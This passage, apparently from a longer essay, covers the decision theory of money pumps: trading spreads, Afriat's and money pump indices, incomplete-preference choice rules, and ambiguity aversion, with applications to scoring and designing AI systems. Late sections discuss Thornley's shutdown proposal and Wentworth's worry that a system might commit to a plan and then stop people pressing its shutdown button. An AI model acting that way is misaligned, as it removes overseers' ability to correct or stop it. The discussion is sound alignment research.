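Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that strict priorities can have unwanted results. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive anywhere, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid most of this problem, but leave open how to build the system.

One reply to the objection that AI systems should learn with sets of probabilities is to distinguish how a system learns from what it learns about. A robot can use ordinary Bayesian methods, with exact probabilities, to learn preferences that are incomplete. It could have an exact probability for every hypothesis about its user and still quote separate buying and selling prices on the user's behalf.

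## How much inconsistency a given trading cost protects

When an agent buys and sells at a single price, any inconsistency in its probabilities gives a trader a sure gain. A gap between the agent's buying and selling prices removes some of these gains. For both beliefs and preferences, we can calculate the smallest trading cost at which nobody can profit from a given inconsistency.

### The threshold for beliefs

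Suppose an agent gives event A a probability of 0.30, event B a probability of 0.40 and "A or B" a probability of 0.76, although A and B can't both happen. If the agent trades tickets at these prices, a trader can buy one ticket each on A and B from it for a total of 0.70 and sell it a ticket on "A or B" for 0.76. The payoffs cancel, so the trader keeps 0.06, or 0.02 per ticket traded, whatever happens.

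If the agent sells at 0.02 above its stated probabilities and buys at 0.02 below them, the trader pays 0.32 and 0.42, receives 0.74 and gains nothing. With a half-spread of 0.01, the trader would still gain 0.03.

The same number, 0.02, is how far the agent's probabilities are from being consistent. If the agent raises 0.30 and 0.40 by 0.02 each and lowers 0.76 by 0.02, the first two become 0.32 and 0.42, which add up to the third, 0.74. At least one of the three changes must be 0.02 or more, because together they have to close a gap of 0.06.

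This is true in general. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, prove that the best sure gain per ticket equals the largest change to any one probability in the best possible correction. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event Eᵢ, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets on Eᵢ that the trader buys, with a negative number for sales. The trader's gain in outcome ω is

Σ bᵢ · [1_Eᵢ(ω) − pᵢ],

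and the trader may use at most one ticket in total, so Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1. Write L for the largest gain the trader can guarantee. The proof has three steps:

1. The gain in the worst outcome equals the lowest expected gain under any probability distribution π, because an average can't be lower than its lowest term. So L is the maximum over b of the minimum over π of Σ bᵢ · [π(Eᵢ) − pᵢ].
2. This sum is linear in b and linear in π. The minimax theorem therefore allows us to take the maximum and the minimum in the opposite order without changing the result.
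3. Once π is fixed, the trader does best to bet everything on the event whose stated probability is furthest from π. The gain is then the largest of the differences |π(Eᵢ) − pᵢ|.

Therefore

L = min over π of max over i of |π(Eᵢ) − pᵢ|.

The link to trading costs is not in their paper, but it takes only one more step. With a half-spread of h, each ticket costs the trader h more, so the best sure gain falls to L − h and disappears when h reaches L. The one-period theorem for markets with spreads gives the same answer, because it requires a pricing measure within h of every stated probability, and L is the smallest h for which one exists. A fee of h per ticket, paid by the trader, would have the same effect.

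A half-spread of exactly L rules out sure gains, but may still allow a bet that cannot lose and might win. Any wider half-spread rules out those bets too, because it leaves room to adjust the pricing measure slightly so that every outcome has a positive probability.

The threshold depends on which events the agent prices. Andrews and Sarkar, who use L to score language models' forecasts of share returns, point out that adding events can raise L but never lower it. A spread that protects an agent quoting three tickets may be too narrow once the agent quotes a fourth.

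### The threshold for preferences

Let w(i, j) be the most an agent will pay to swap item i for item j, and let k(i, j) be what it costs a trader to make that swap. A loop of swaps is profitable if the agent's payments around it add up to more than the trader's costs. No loop is profitable if and only if some utility function u satisfies

w(i, j) ≤ u(j) − u(i) + k(i, j) for every swap.

The function u measures utility in money. The condition allows the agent to pay more for a swap than its value under u, by at most what the swap costs the trader.

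Suppose an agent will pay 2 cents to swap A for B, 2 cents to swap B for C, and 2 cents to swap C for A. If each swap costs the trader 1 cent, the trader takes in 6 cents per round, spends 3 and keeps 3. No utility function satisfies the condition, because adding the three inequalities cancels the utilities and leaves 6 ≤ 3. If each swap costs 3 cents, the trader would lose 3 cents per round. The condition then holds even if A, B and C have the same utility, since 2 ≤ 0 + 3.

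The same cancellation shows that a utility function of this kind always rules out profitable loops. Conversely, suppose that no loop is profitable. Let u(j) be the largest profit the trader can make from any sequence of swaps that ends with the agent holding j, including the sequence with no swaps. This maximum exists because going round a loop never adds to the profit. A trader who has made u(i) and left the agent holding i can then swap i for j, so u(j) is at least u(i) + w(i, j) − k(i, j). Rearranging this gives the condition.

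The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths in a network, carries out this calculation. It sets every u to 0, then goes through the list of swaps repeatedly, raising u(j) to u(i) + w(i, j) − k(i, j) wherever it is lower. With n items, the u values stop changing within n − 1 passes if no loop is profitable, so if the nth pass still raises one of them, there is a profitable loop.

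For example, suppose the agent would pay 5 cents to swap A for B, 1 cent to swap B for C and nothing to swap C for A, and each swap costs the trader 2 cents. The algorithm settles at utilities of 0 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. The trader would gain 3 cents on the first swap and lose those 3 cents over the other two. When every swap costs the same, the threshold is the highest average payment per swap around any loop. That average is 2 cents both here and in the earlier example.

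Kováčová, Menz and Patel (2025), in *Non-conservative optimal transport*, prove the corresponding theorem for markets where people exchange assets directly, as with currencies. In these markets, a loop is profitable if it multiplies the trader's holding by more than 1, and a list of consistent prices takes the place of the utility function. Taking logarithms turns the products of exchange rates into sums like those above. They name Bellman–Ford as a way to check for profitable loops, and note that exchange rates can include a fee per unit but not a flat fee.

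### Afriat's index and the money pump index

Economists developed similar measures to test whether shoppers maximise utility. A shopper who buys one basket reveals a preference for it over any other basket that would have cost no more. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out any chain of these preferences that leads back to its starting basket if at least one rejected basket in the chain was cheaper than the one bought instead. Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases fits some utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP.

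*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example of a violation, which is scaled up here. A shopper spends $10 in each of two weeks.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a roll | Basket bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 4 apples and 8 rolls | $5 |
| Week 2 | $1.00 | $0.50 | 10 apples | $8 |

A trader who starts with 4 apples and 8 rolls can sell them to the shopper for $10 in week 1 and buy 10 apples for $5. In week 2, the trader can sell the shopper those 10 apples for $10 and replace the original stock for $8. The trader ends with the same goods and an extra $7.

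*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) defines the money pump index of a loop as the trader's gain divided by the shopper's spending. In this example, the index is 7/20, or 35%.

Afriat's efficiency index instead relaxes the test by multiplying every budget by a factor e between 0 and 1. A purchase then reveals a preference only over baskets that cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the violations disappear. The week 2 comparison drops out once e falls below 0.8, which breaks the loop, so the index is 0.8.

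To compare the two indices as thresholds, suppose the trader's costs are a fixed percentage of what the shopper spends.

| Trading cost | Trader's profit in week 1 | Trader's profit in week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $2.00 | $7.00 |
| 10% | $4.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| 25% | $2.50 | −$0.50 | $2.00 |
| 40% | $1.00 | −$2.00 | −$1.00 |

The trader can't profit from the loop only if the trading cost is at least 35%, the money pump index. A cost of 20%, which Afriat's index of 0.8 might suggest is enough, doesn't protect the shopper. Even at 25% the trader makes $2, because the profit in week 1 more than covers the loss in week 2. If the purchases contain several loops that violate GARP, the threshold is the highest money pump index among them.

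The gap between the indices can be much larger. Echenique and colleagues explain that Afriat's index depends only on the smallest gain in a loop, while the money pump index adds up all the gains. In one version of their example, a shopper spends $0.10, $0.10 and $1.00 on three baskets. The first two each cost exactly as much as the next basket in the loop, so even the smallest cut in budgets breaks the loop and Afriat's index is 1, its value for a perfectly consistent shopper. But the third costs $0.99 more than the next basket, so a trader could extract 82.5% of the shopper's spending.

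According to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), Afriat's index is by far the most widely used measure of how rational a set of choices is. Researchers often take a value of 0.8 to mean that the shopper wastes 20% of their income. Echenique objects that in one example, the shopper could have bought the same two baskets for 35% less. He prefers a narrower reading, that for some utility function, the shopper could never have done better while spending 20% less.

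Echenique, Lee and Shum calculated their index from two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. Purchases by 396 of the households violated GARP, but the typical index was only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. The researchers could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained the violations.

*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) reports the highest index of any loop for each of the 396 households. The median is 8%, so a trading cost of 8% of spending would make every such loop unprofitable for about half of them. A cost of 13% would protect about three quarters, and a cost of 40% would protect them all. No one was trying to exploit these households, and Echenique, Lee and Shum call their arbitrager "a fictional character".

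A threshold also doesn't measure how much a trader could take in total. Echenique describes two shoppers, Alice and Bob, whose purchases switch between two sets of tastes. Alice follows the second set once in ten periods, and Bob follows it every other period. Both have an Afriat index of 0.8, but a trader who could rearrange all ten of a shopper's purchases would gain 0.6 of one period's budget from Alice and three periods' budgets from Bob.

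Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, call this largest possible gain the total money pump. They relate it to the inequalities

u(s) ≤ u(t) + pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) + εₜ,

where xₜ is the basket bought at prices pₜ, and εₜ ≥ 0 is an allowance for error in period t. Rearranged, this is the condition for swaps, with εₜ as the trading cost. They prove that the smallest possible sum of these allowances equals the total money pump. So if someone could set a separate trading cost for each period, the costs that just prevented every pump would add up to exactly what a trader could have extracted without them.

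A positive total money pump doesn't always indicate inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone buys one litre of milk at $1 when poor and two litres at $2 each when rich, spending $5 in total. Buying two litres at the low price and one at the high price would have cost $4, so the total money pump is $1. But the purchases satisfy GARP, because the buyer may not have had $2 to spend when milk was cheap. Measuring utility in money assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the agent.

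### Using the thresholds to score AI systems

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes measures of this kind for testing and training language models. The tester invents a set of choice problems, collects a model's answers and calculates how far they are from consistent, without needing to know the right answers. De Finetti's and Afriat's theorems hold in both directions, so if a model's answers pass a test based on one of them, no further test of those answers could show a violation of the same standard.

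Andrews describes three scores, each of which could also serve as a penalty in training:

- **Beliefs.** The score is L, the best sure gain per ticket.
- **Preferences.** The model divides budgets between goods at various prices, and the score is 1 minus Afriat's index. An exact tie can hide a violation, as in the shopper with an index of 1, but drawing the prices at random from a continuous range makes ties almost impossible.
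- **Both together.** The model divides budgets between assets that pay out in different states of the world. The score measures how far its choices are from fitting one probability distribution and one utility function, using a theorem that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved in 2015. A model could pass the other two tests and still fail this one. But this test looks only at choices, so a model that consistently acted on different probabilities from the ones it states could pass it.

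These scores penalise every departure from consistency, but the threat of exploitation is a reason to reduce L only until it no longer exceeds a trader's cost per ticket. Reducing it further needs another justification, such as better forecasts or better decisions. Andrews warns that consistency is not enough for good behaviour, since a model with terrible goals could pass every test. The third test may also be too strict, because it rules out preferring known risks to unknown ones, which some people might want in an AI system.

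### How wide a spread must be to explain option prices

Gerhold and Gülüm (2016) calculate a similar threshold for options in *Consistency of option prices under bid-ask spreads*. They find how wide the spread on the underlying share must be for a given set of option prices to allow no arbitrage.

Suppose a share can be bought or sold at 100 today, interest is zero, and a call with a strike of 90 costs 7. If the share will also have no spread when the call expires, the call is too cheap, because a trader can buy it, sell the share short and keep at least 100 − 7 − 90 = 3. Now suppose the share may have a spread of up to ε at expiry, and the call pays out according to a reference price within that spread. Buying back the share could then cost ε more than the reference price, so the trader can count on only 3 − ε. The call can therefore trade at 7 without allowing arbitrage only if ε is at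 least 3, and the theorem for options with a single expiry date shows that 3 is enough.

If the bid-ask spread has no limit, almost any set of prices can be free of arbitrage. In one example, a share costs 2 today, a call on it with a strike of 1 that expires tomorrow costs 100, and the same call with a later expiry date costs 1. These prices allow no arbitrage if tomorrow's bid for the share is 2 and the ask is 200. So to judge whether trading costs make an agent's inconsistency harmless, we have to compare the cost it would take with the cost traders actually pay.

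With several expiry dates, the threshold is harder to find. Gerhold and Gülüm derived conditions that the prices must satisfy and conjectured that these were also sufficient. Lee (2026), in *Multi-maturity consistency of option prices under bounded bid–ask spreads*, corrected a sign in the conditions and found prices that pass every test but still allow a sure gain. When the spread can be at most 1, the example works as follows:

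- The trader sells a call with a strike of 3 for 4.99. The trader also buys two thirds of a share at 6.01 per share, and a third of a later call with a strike of 5 at 2.01 per call. This leaves 0.31 in hand.
- If the reference price is below 3 when the earlier call expires, the trader owes nothing on it and sells the shares.
- If the reference price is 3 or more, the trader sells a whole share, a third of it short. After paying out on the call, the trader has at least 2 left. Buying back the missing third later costs at most 2, after counting the payoff from the later call.

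The trader keeps at least 0.31 in every case. The tests missed this strategy because it switches between two positions depending on the share price at the first date. An agent could likewise pass many separate checks of its prices, each properly allowing for trading costs, and still be exploitable by a strategy that none of the checks covered.

### Losses that trading costs do not prevent

Trading costs may deter an exploiter, but an agent can still lose money by paying those costs to trade in a circle. Suppose the agent with three 2-cent preferences uses an exchange where A, B and C have the same price and each swap has a 1-cent fee. It values each swap at 2 cents, so it pays the fee three times and ends up with A again and 3 cents less. With a 1.9-cent fee, it would lose 5.7 cents per round. It would stop only if the fee exceeded 2 cents.

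When the agent pays the fees, its weakest preference in the loop determines when it stops. The agent that would pay 5 cents, 1 cent and nothing never completes a round if there is any fee, because it won't pay to swap C for A. A trader who pays the costs can use the gain on one swap to cover the loss on another. Afriat's index, which depends on the weakest preference, therefore corresponds to costs the agent pays, and the money pump index to costs the trader pays.

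Small errors that trading costs make unexploitable can also add up. The condition for swaps lets the agent overpay by up to the trading cost each time. If that cost is 3 cents, a chain of 100 swaps could leave the agent $3 worse off by its own utility function, even though no loop of swaps is profitable. Echenique describes work by Paweł Dziewulski that interprets Afriat's index as a measure of how poorly a consumer can tell similar baskets apart. Such a consumer might accept a long series of swaps, each for a basket that seems no worse than the last, and end up with one that is clearly worse than the first.

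A small trading cost can also protect inconsistent beliefs. Suppose exactly one of 100 outcomes will occur, and an agent gives each a probability of 0.02, so the probabilities add up to 2. It also gives a probability of 0.50 to the event that one of the first 50 occurs, although its separate probabilities for those 50 add up to 1. A half-spread of 0.01 prevents traders from making a sure profit, because giving every outcome a probability of 0.01 fits all the quotes. But when buying insurance against the first 50 outcomes, the agent could pay twice as much if it valued them one at a time as it would if it valued them together.

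## Incomplete preferences in sequences of trades

A spread can protect an agent from a trader who combines the agent's prices in a single round. But offers often come one after another, and the agent may hold something different each time. Its safety then also depends on how it chooses between options it cannot rank.

Suppose the agent that buys rain tickets at 0.30 and sells them at 0.50 does so because it considers every probability of rain in that range reasonable. Its preferences are then incomplete. It has no preference between a rain ticket and 0.45 in cash, and it still has none if the cash falls to 0.35, although it prefers 0.45 to 0.35.

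A trader can try to exploit this gap. The agent holds 0.45, and the trader offers it a ticket for the whole amount. The agent doesn't consider the ticket worse than the cash, so it may accept. The trader then offers 0.35 for the ticket, and the agent may accept again because it doesn't consider this cash worse than the ticket. It now has 0.35, when it could have kept 0.45 by doing nothing. In general, the agent swaps A for B and then B for A⁻, which is like A but slightly worse.

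In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this pump non-forcing, because the agent's preferences don't require it to make both swaps. He considers it a poor scheme for an exploiter, because the agent might keep the ticket, and then the trader has only sold a ticket for 0.45.

### Three rules for choosing without a preference

The agent in this example accepts anything that is no worse than what it has. Two other rules avoid the loss.

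Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) proposes one of them. It drops the completeness axiom and adds an assumption of inertia, which means that the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers it to the status quo. With inertia, the agent's incomplete preferences produce a bid-ask spread. The agent buys rain tickets only below 0.30 and sells them only above 0.50, where the trade beats the status quo under every probability it considers reasonable.

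Elliott Thornley, who rejects the money pump for completeness, suggests that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent may give up 0.45 for the ticket but must then refuse to sell it for 0.35.

| Rule | Pay 0.45 for the ticket? | Then sell it for 0.35? | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take anything no worse | Allowed | Allowed | 0.35 in cash |
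| Inertia | No | Does not arise | 0.45 in cash |
| Never take less than something turned down | Allowed | No | A ticket, which the agent does not consider worse than 0.45 |

Thornley argues that his rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided the preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee the offers. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. With foresight, it would have turned down A only if at least one of B and C was not worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule requires the agent to take C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and the agent would not have turned down A.

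An agent can follow inertia without foresight or memory. Each swap gives it something it prefers to what it had, so if its preferences are transitive, it always holds something at least as good as what it started with. Thornley's rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, so an AI agent that began each session with no record of the last one could follow inertia but not Thornley's rule.

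Copies of an agent raise a similar problem. Suppose one copy has a rain ticket and another has 0.45 in cash. A trader buys the ticket from the first copy for 0.35 and sells it to the second for 0.45. Neither copy has broken Thornley's rule, but together they have lost 0.10. Copies that follow this rule would need a shared memory to prevent the loss, but inertial copies would refuse both trades.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

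Gustafsson also constructs a money pump meant to force an agent with incomplete preferences into a loss. It relies on a principle of precaution, under which an agent should not turn down an option if doing so might leave it with a worse version of that option and could not lead to anything it prefers to that option.

Suppose someone has a job in law and has no preference between it and a job in music, even if the pay for either falls by £200 a year. She knows that she will receive four offers in turn, and that she can keep her present job by refusing them all:

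1. the law job with £100 less pay
2. the law job with £200 less pay
3. the music job
4. the music job with £100 less pay.

Gustafsson reasons backwards:

- At the fourth offer, she has no preference between her law job and the music job with less pay, so she might choose either.
- At the third offer, refusing might therefore leave her with the music job at lower pay, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the music job. Precaution tells her to accept.
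- At the second offer, the real choice is between the law job with £200 less and the music job. She might choose either.
- At the first offer, refusing might leave her with the law job at £200 less, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the law job at £100 less. Precaution tells her to accept.

She loses £100 a year that she could have kept. But the argument fails if she follows either of the other rules. An inertial agent refuses all four offers. Under Thornley's rule, someone who has turned down the music job at full pay won't take it for £100 less, and someone who has turned down a £100 cut in the law job won't accept a £200 cut. So if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with one of the two jobs at full pay, and she has no reason to accept the cut.

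Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind because they violate a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which holds that only the options still open to an agent, not those it turned down earlier, should affect which choices are rational. Inertia seems to violate the principle too, because two agents with the same options will choose differently if they hold different things.

The sunk-cost objection is persuasive when considering the past leads an agent to give up something it would otherwise prefer. Here the agent has no preference between the remaining options, so it can use the past to choose between them without giving up a preferred option.

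Gustafsson also has a different aim from someone predicting how AI systems will behave. He asks what rationality requires, and he sets aside how likely a money pump is because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to meet. Anyone predicting AI behavior has to consider that likelihood. If a capable system can avoid loss by remembering what it has turned down, the threat of loss gives it no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences, even if some philosophers would call its rule irrational.

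The dispute also affects the other axioms because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete. The pump against an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A does not need this assumption.

### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves that a rule close to Thornley's protects agents with gaps in their preferences across a wide range of situations. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is *opportunistic*, a stricter standard, if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to.

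The theorems require that an agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. This condition is weaker than transitivity. An agent that meets it can't be forced into a loss when outcomes are certain, even if it never looks ahead.

To be opportunistic, the agent needs a better way to choose. Petersen's rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, works in two steps:

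1. Consider the plans that are still available. Discard any that are worse than another, along with any that the agent considers exactly as good as a discarded one.
2. Of the plans that remain, choose any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point.

In the rain example, the second step rules out selling the ticket for 0.35, because the agent could earlier have planned to keep 0.45. Petersen proves that the rule works for agents that plan in different ways.

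| How the agent plans | If outcomes are certain | If outcomes are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best plan now, and reconsiders at every step | Opportunistic | Opportunistic, if the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Predicts its own later choices | Opportunistic | Opportunistic |

Dominated outcomes are easiest to avoid for an agent that chooses a plan and sticks to it. Petersen shows that an agent that predicts its own later choices but ignores the options it had earlier can still end up with a dominated outcome.

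These theorems refute the claim that incomplete preferences by themselves lead an agent to dominated strategies. But Petersen assumes the agent's probabilities are exact, even though he allows gaps in what it values, and this limit matters for agents with spreads. The results for uncertain outcomes therefore don't cover an agent that is undecided about the chance of rain and learns more about the weather between trades.

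In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) draw partly on the work of Thornley, Bales and Petersen. They argue that AI developers need not aim for a single utility function and could instead build tool-like systems with preferences that are only locally coherent.

### Whether the gaps survive

One objection to these rules is that an agent following them will come to look as if it had complete preferences. Suppose the agent has paid 0.45 for a rain ticket and then refuses an offer of 0.48 for it. Under Thornley's rule, it will never sell the ticket for less than 0.48 after that. Someone who saw only its trades might conclude that it values the ticket at 0.48 or more. A copy of the agent that had sold its ticket for 0.35 would refuse to pay more than that to buy it back.

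Thornley accepts that this can happen, but only after the agent has turned down, for every pair of options it can't rank, something it prefers to one of them. That could take a very long time, or never happen.

The objection matters because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems safe to shut down. The idea is that a system with no preference between earlier and later shutdown has no reason to spend resources influencing when someone presses the shutdown button. If its preferences became complete, it might acquire such a reason.

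Petersen replies that we should distinguish the options an agent may choose from the one it does choose. A mule that can't rank hay against water may walk towards either. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it didn't necessarily prefer hay from the start. If the agent knows which choices lie ahead, following the rule never reduces the set of plans it could have chosen at the outset.

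Choices the agent did not foresee are more difficult. Petersen proves that the agent's choices stay open if the unforeseen ones involve no new options. If new options appear, some gaps in its preferences may close in practice, but not all of them. Suppose someone can rank any two jobs within law, within music or within medicine, but never across these fields. At least three jobs will always remain open to her, one in each field.

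The proof requires that an agent who can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. An agent that quotes a spread doesn't meet this condition. For example, it can compare a rain ticket with 0.20 in cash, and 0.20 with 0.45, but not the ticket with 0.45. So we can't use the limit to work out how far a history of trades could narrow the range of prices on which such an agent acts.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks Petersen's distinction misses the problem, because what matters for shutdown is how the system behaves once it has chosen a plan. A system that could equally have planned for the shutdown button to be pressed or not might pick one plan and then stop people from changing it. Petersen agrees that the rule isn't enough to make a system safe to shut down, and says Thornley's proposal adds further requirements for this purpose. The theorems show that gaps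 in preferences need not cause losses, but not that these gaps keep a system indifferent to shutdown after it has started to act.

### When learning exposes an agent

An agent can have complete preferences and still treat unknown odds differently from known ones. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in one urn are red, and nobody knows the proportion in the other. Many people are *ambiguity-averse* and would rather bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both preferences, because it would have to be below one half to explain the preference when betting on red and above one half to explain the preference when betting on black.

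Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that such agents face a money pump under very general conditions. Others had reached similar conclusions for particular theories or ways of choosing. For instance, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) showed that ambiguity-averse agents can choose dominated plans, but claimed that agents who predict their own later choices avoid this problem.

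An agent that values each bet at its lowest expected payoff has complete preferences, because it gives every bet one value. Suppose it thinks a coin has an even chance of landing heads, and that a new drug has between a 0.40 and 0.60 chance of working. It values a ticket that pays $100 on heads at $50, and a ticket that pays $100 on tails at the same amount. It values a ticket that pays $100 if the drug works at only $40, and does the same for a ticket that pays $100 if the drug fails.

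Suppose the agent could learn whether the coin and the drug "match", meaning that the coin lands heads and the drug works, or the coin lands tails and the drug fails.

| Ticket on | Heads, drug works (match) | Tails, drug fails (match) | Heads, drug fails (no match) | Tails, drug works (no match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $100 | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Drug works | $100 | 0 | 0 | $100 |
| Tails | 0 | $100 | 0 | $100 |
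| Drug fails | 0 | $100 | $100 | 0 |

If they match, the ticket on heads pays exactly when the drug works, and if they don't, it pays exactly when the drug fails. If the agent updates each of its probabilities in the usual way, the ticket on heads will be worth $40 whichever it learns. It knows this in advance. It now prefers the ticket on heads to the one on the drug working, but will lose this preference whatever it finds out.

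The general proof assumes no particular method of valuing bets or updating probabilities. It needs only the two initial preferences, for heads over "drug works" and for tails over "drug fails":

1. Suppose the agent learns that the coin and the drug match. The tickets in each pair then pay the same, so it is indifferent between them and both preferences disappear.
2. Suppose it learns that they don't match. The ticket on heads now pays the same as the one on the drug failing, and the ticket on tails pays the same as the one on the drug working.
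3. If it still prefers heads to "drug works" in this case, it must also prefer "drug fails" to tails. This reverses its second initial preference.
4. If it doesn't still prefer heads to "drug works", it has lost its first initial preference.

So the agent has at least one preference, for X over Y, that it knows it will lose or reverse whatever it learns.

#### The pump and its assumptions

A trader can exploit this preference. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket on heads that carries a $1 charge, so the ticket is worth $49 to it. The trader offers to leave the agent alone for $5. If the agent refuses, it will learn whether the coin and the drug match, and can then swap its ticket for one on the drug working that carries no charge. The agent knows it would swap, because after learning this it will value the drug ticket at $40 and its own at $39. It also values the drug ticket at $40 now,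 and paying the $5 leaves it with $44, so it pays. It could have kept its original ticket without paying the $5 by refusing both offers.

Elga and Gustafsson rely on these assumptions:

- The agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and stay so after it learns something. Its preferences between final outcomes don't change.
- After learning something, it ignores what a bet would have paid in outcomes that are no longer possible.
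- Any bet can be made slightly worse, and if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does after a small enough penalty on X.
- The agent understands the situation, chooses rationally, and takes its own predictable future choices into account.

The last assumption isn't essential, because agents that don't predict their own later choices face another pump. Suppose such an agent starts with the drug ticket and $1. It swaps them for the ticket on heads with a $1 charge, and after learning, it swaps this for the drug ticket alone, so it has lost $1.

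The agent could respond by being resolute, which means deciding at the start to keep the ticket on heads and keeping it whatever it learns. This resembles Thornley's rule for agents with incomplete preferences, but that rule never requires an agent to act against a preference, whereas here the agent has to keep a ticket worth $39 to it when it could have one worth $40. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, but a developer could build a system that keeps to its plans.

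Another reply is to change how the agent updates, so that bets that could have paid in outcomes it has since ruled out still affect its preferences. The reversal then need not occur. Elga and Gustafsson find this implausible. Suppose a lottery draws a number from 1 to 500, and someone learns that it is either 5 or 18. To compare two tickets, they only need to look at what each pays on those two numbers.

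The argument also doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose an inertial agent considers the same range of probabilities for the drug. It has no preference between the ticket on heads and the ticket on the drug working, because the comparison depends on which probability is right. It would refuse to pay the $5. If it learned of a match, it would swap its ticket for the drug ticket, which would pay in the same outcomes without the charge. If it learned there was no match, it would keep its ticket. It would end up $1 better off after a match than if it had never traded, and no worse off otherwise. Against such agents, Elga and Gustafsson refer to Gustafsson's separate arguments for completeness.

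#### What trading costs change

Elga and Gustafsson don't consider trading costs, but the effect of those costs in this example is easy to work out. The agent values the ticket on heads at $10 more than the drug ticket, which limits what the trader can take. With a charge of $1 on the first ticket, the agent will pay up to $9 to be left alone, and with a charge of one cent, up to $9.99. The trader makes only one trade, so the pump is profitable unless making that trade costs the trader about $10 or more.

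The limit is the same if the agent pays the costs, so the trader can make the pump work as long as a swap costs less than $10. Suppose each swap costs the agent $3. The charge on the first ticket must then exceed $3, or the agent would not swap after learning. If the charge is $4, the agent will still pay up to $6 to be left alone.

Trading costs therefore block the pump only if they are at least as large as the agent's margin of preference. If the agent thought the drug's chance of working was between 0.49 and 0.51, the margin would be $1, and a cost of $1 would block it. Similarly, in loops of swaps, the cost must be at least the agent's average payment per swap.

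### What inertia costs in missed gains

The agent with incoherent quotes for rain could miss a sure gain, although nobody could exploit it. An inertial agent can miss one even if its quotes are coherent. Suppose it has 0.40 in cash. One person offers it a rain ticket for 0.40, and another will then pay 0.45 for the ticket. The agent refuses the first offer because it doesn't prefer the ticket to the cash, so it ends with 0.40 instead of 0.45.

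If the agent knew about both offers, it could compare buying and then selling the ticket with its status quo. That plan gains 0.05 whether or not it rains, so even an inertial agent prefers it to doing nothing. But once the agent has bought the ticket, the ticket is its new status quo, and inertia would lead it not to sell at 0.45, so it is sure of the gain only if it sticks to its plan. Under Petersen's rule, the agent may not refuse the first offer, but it may then either sell the ticket or keep it.

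Wentworth argues that theorists often confuse avoiding exploitation with taking every sure gain. Suppose a system won't trade a mushroom for a pepper, or a pepper for two mushrooms. Nobody can take resources from it with these offers, but it would have gained a mushroom by accepting both. A system with a utility function would have accepted at least one. So a system can avoid being money-pumped without having a utility function.

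Markets can behave in this way even if every participant has a utility function. Suppose one trade takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, even though the two trades together would have left Alice with two more peppers and Bob no worse off.

Nate Soares, who also works on AI alignment, agrees that an agent can avoid money pumps without having a utility function. But he thinks clever participants would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob one of her extra peppers. He expects the most powerful AI systems not to pass up free resources. Wentworth came to accept this argument for markets of highly intelligent agents, but is unsure how far it extends to weaker ones. He also doubts that an AI system that began as a collection of weak parts would necessarily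 change itself in this way as it became more capable. Soares's expectation is about what capable systems will want and be able to do, so it does not follow from the theorems on exploitation.

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes how a system might fill gaps in its own preferences. Suppose it prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because anchovy would need the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, whose utilities differ. The system could be a committee of two members who disagree about anchovy and each veto any swap they dislike.

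Both members may gain from a contract made in advance. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If they veto whichever swap is offered, they have an even chance of mushroom or anchovy. If they agree to accept it, they have an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni. The chance of anchovy is the same either way, and both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain from the contract. After signing, the committee acts as if it liked pepperoni at least as much as anchovy, and anchovy at least as much as mushroom.

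The contract depends on both offers being possible. If the committee were certain to receive only the offer of anchovy for mushroom, the member who dislikes anchovy would have no reason to sign. Negotiating and enforcing the contract may also cost more than the members gain.

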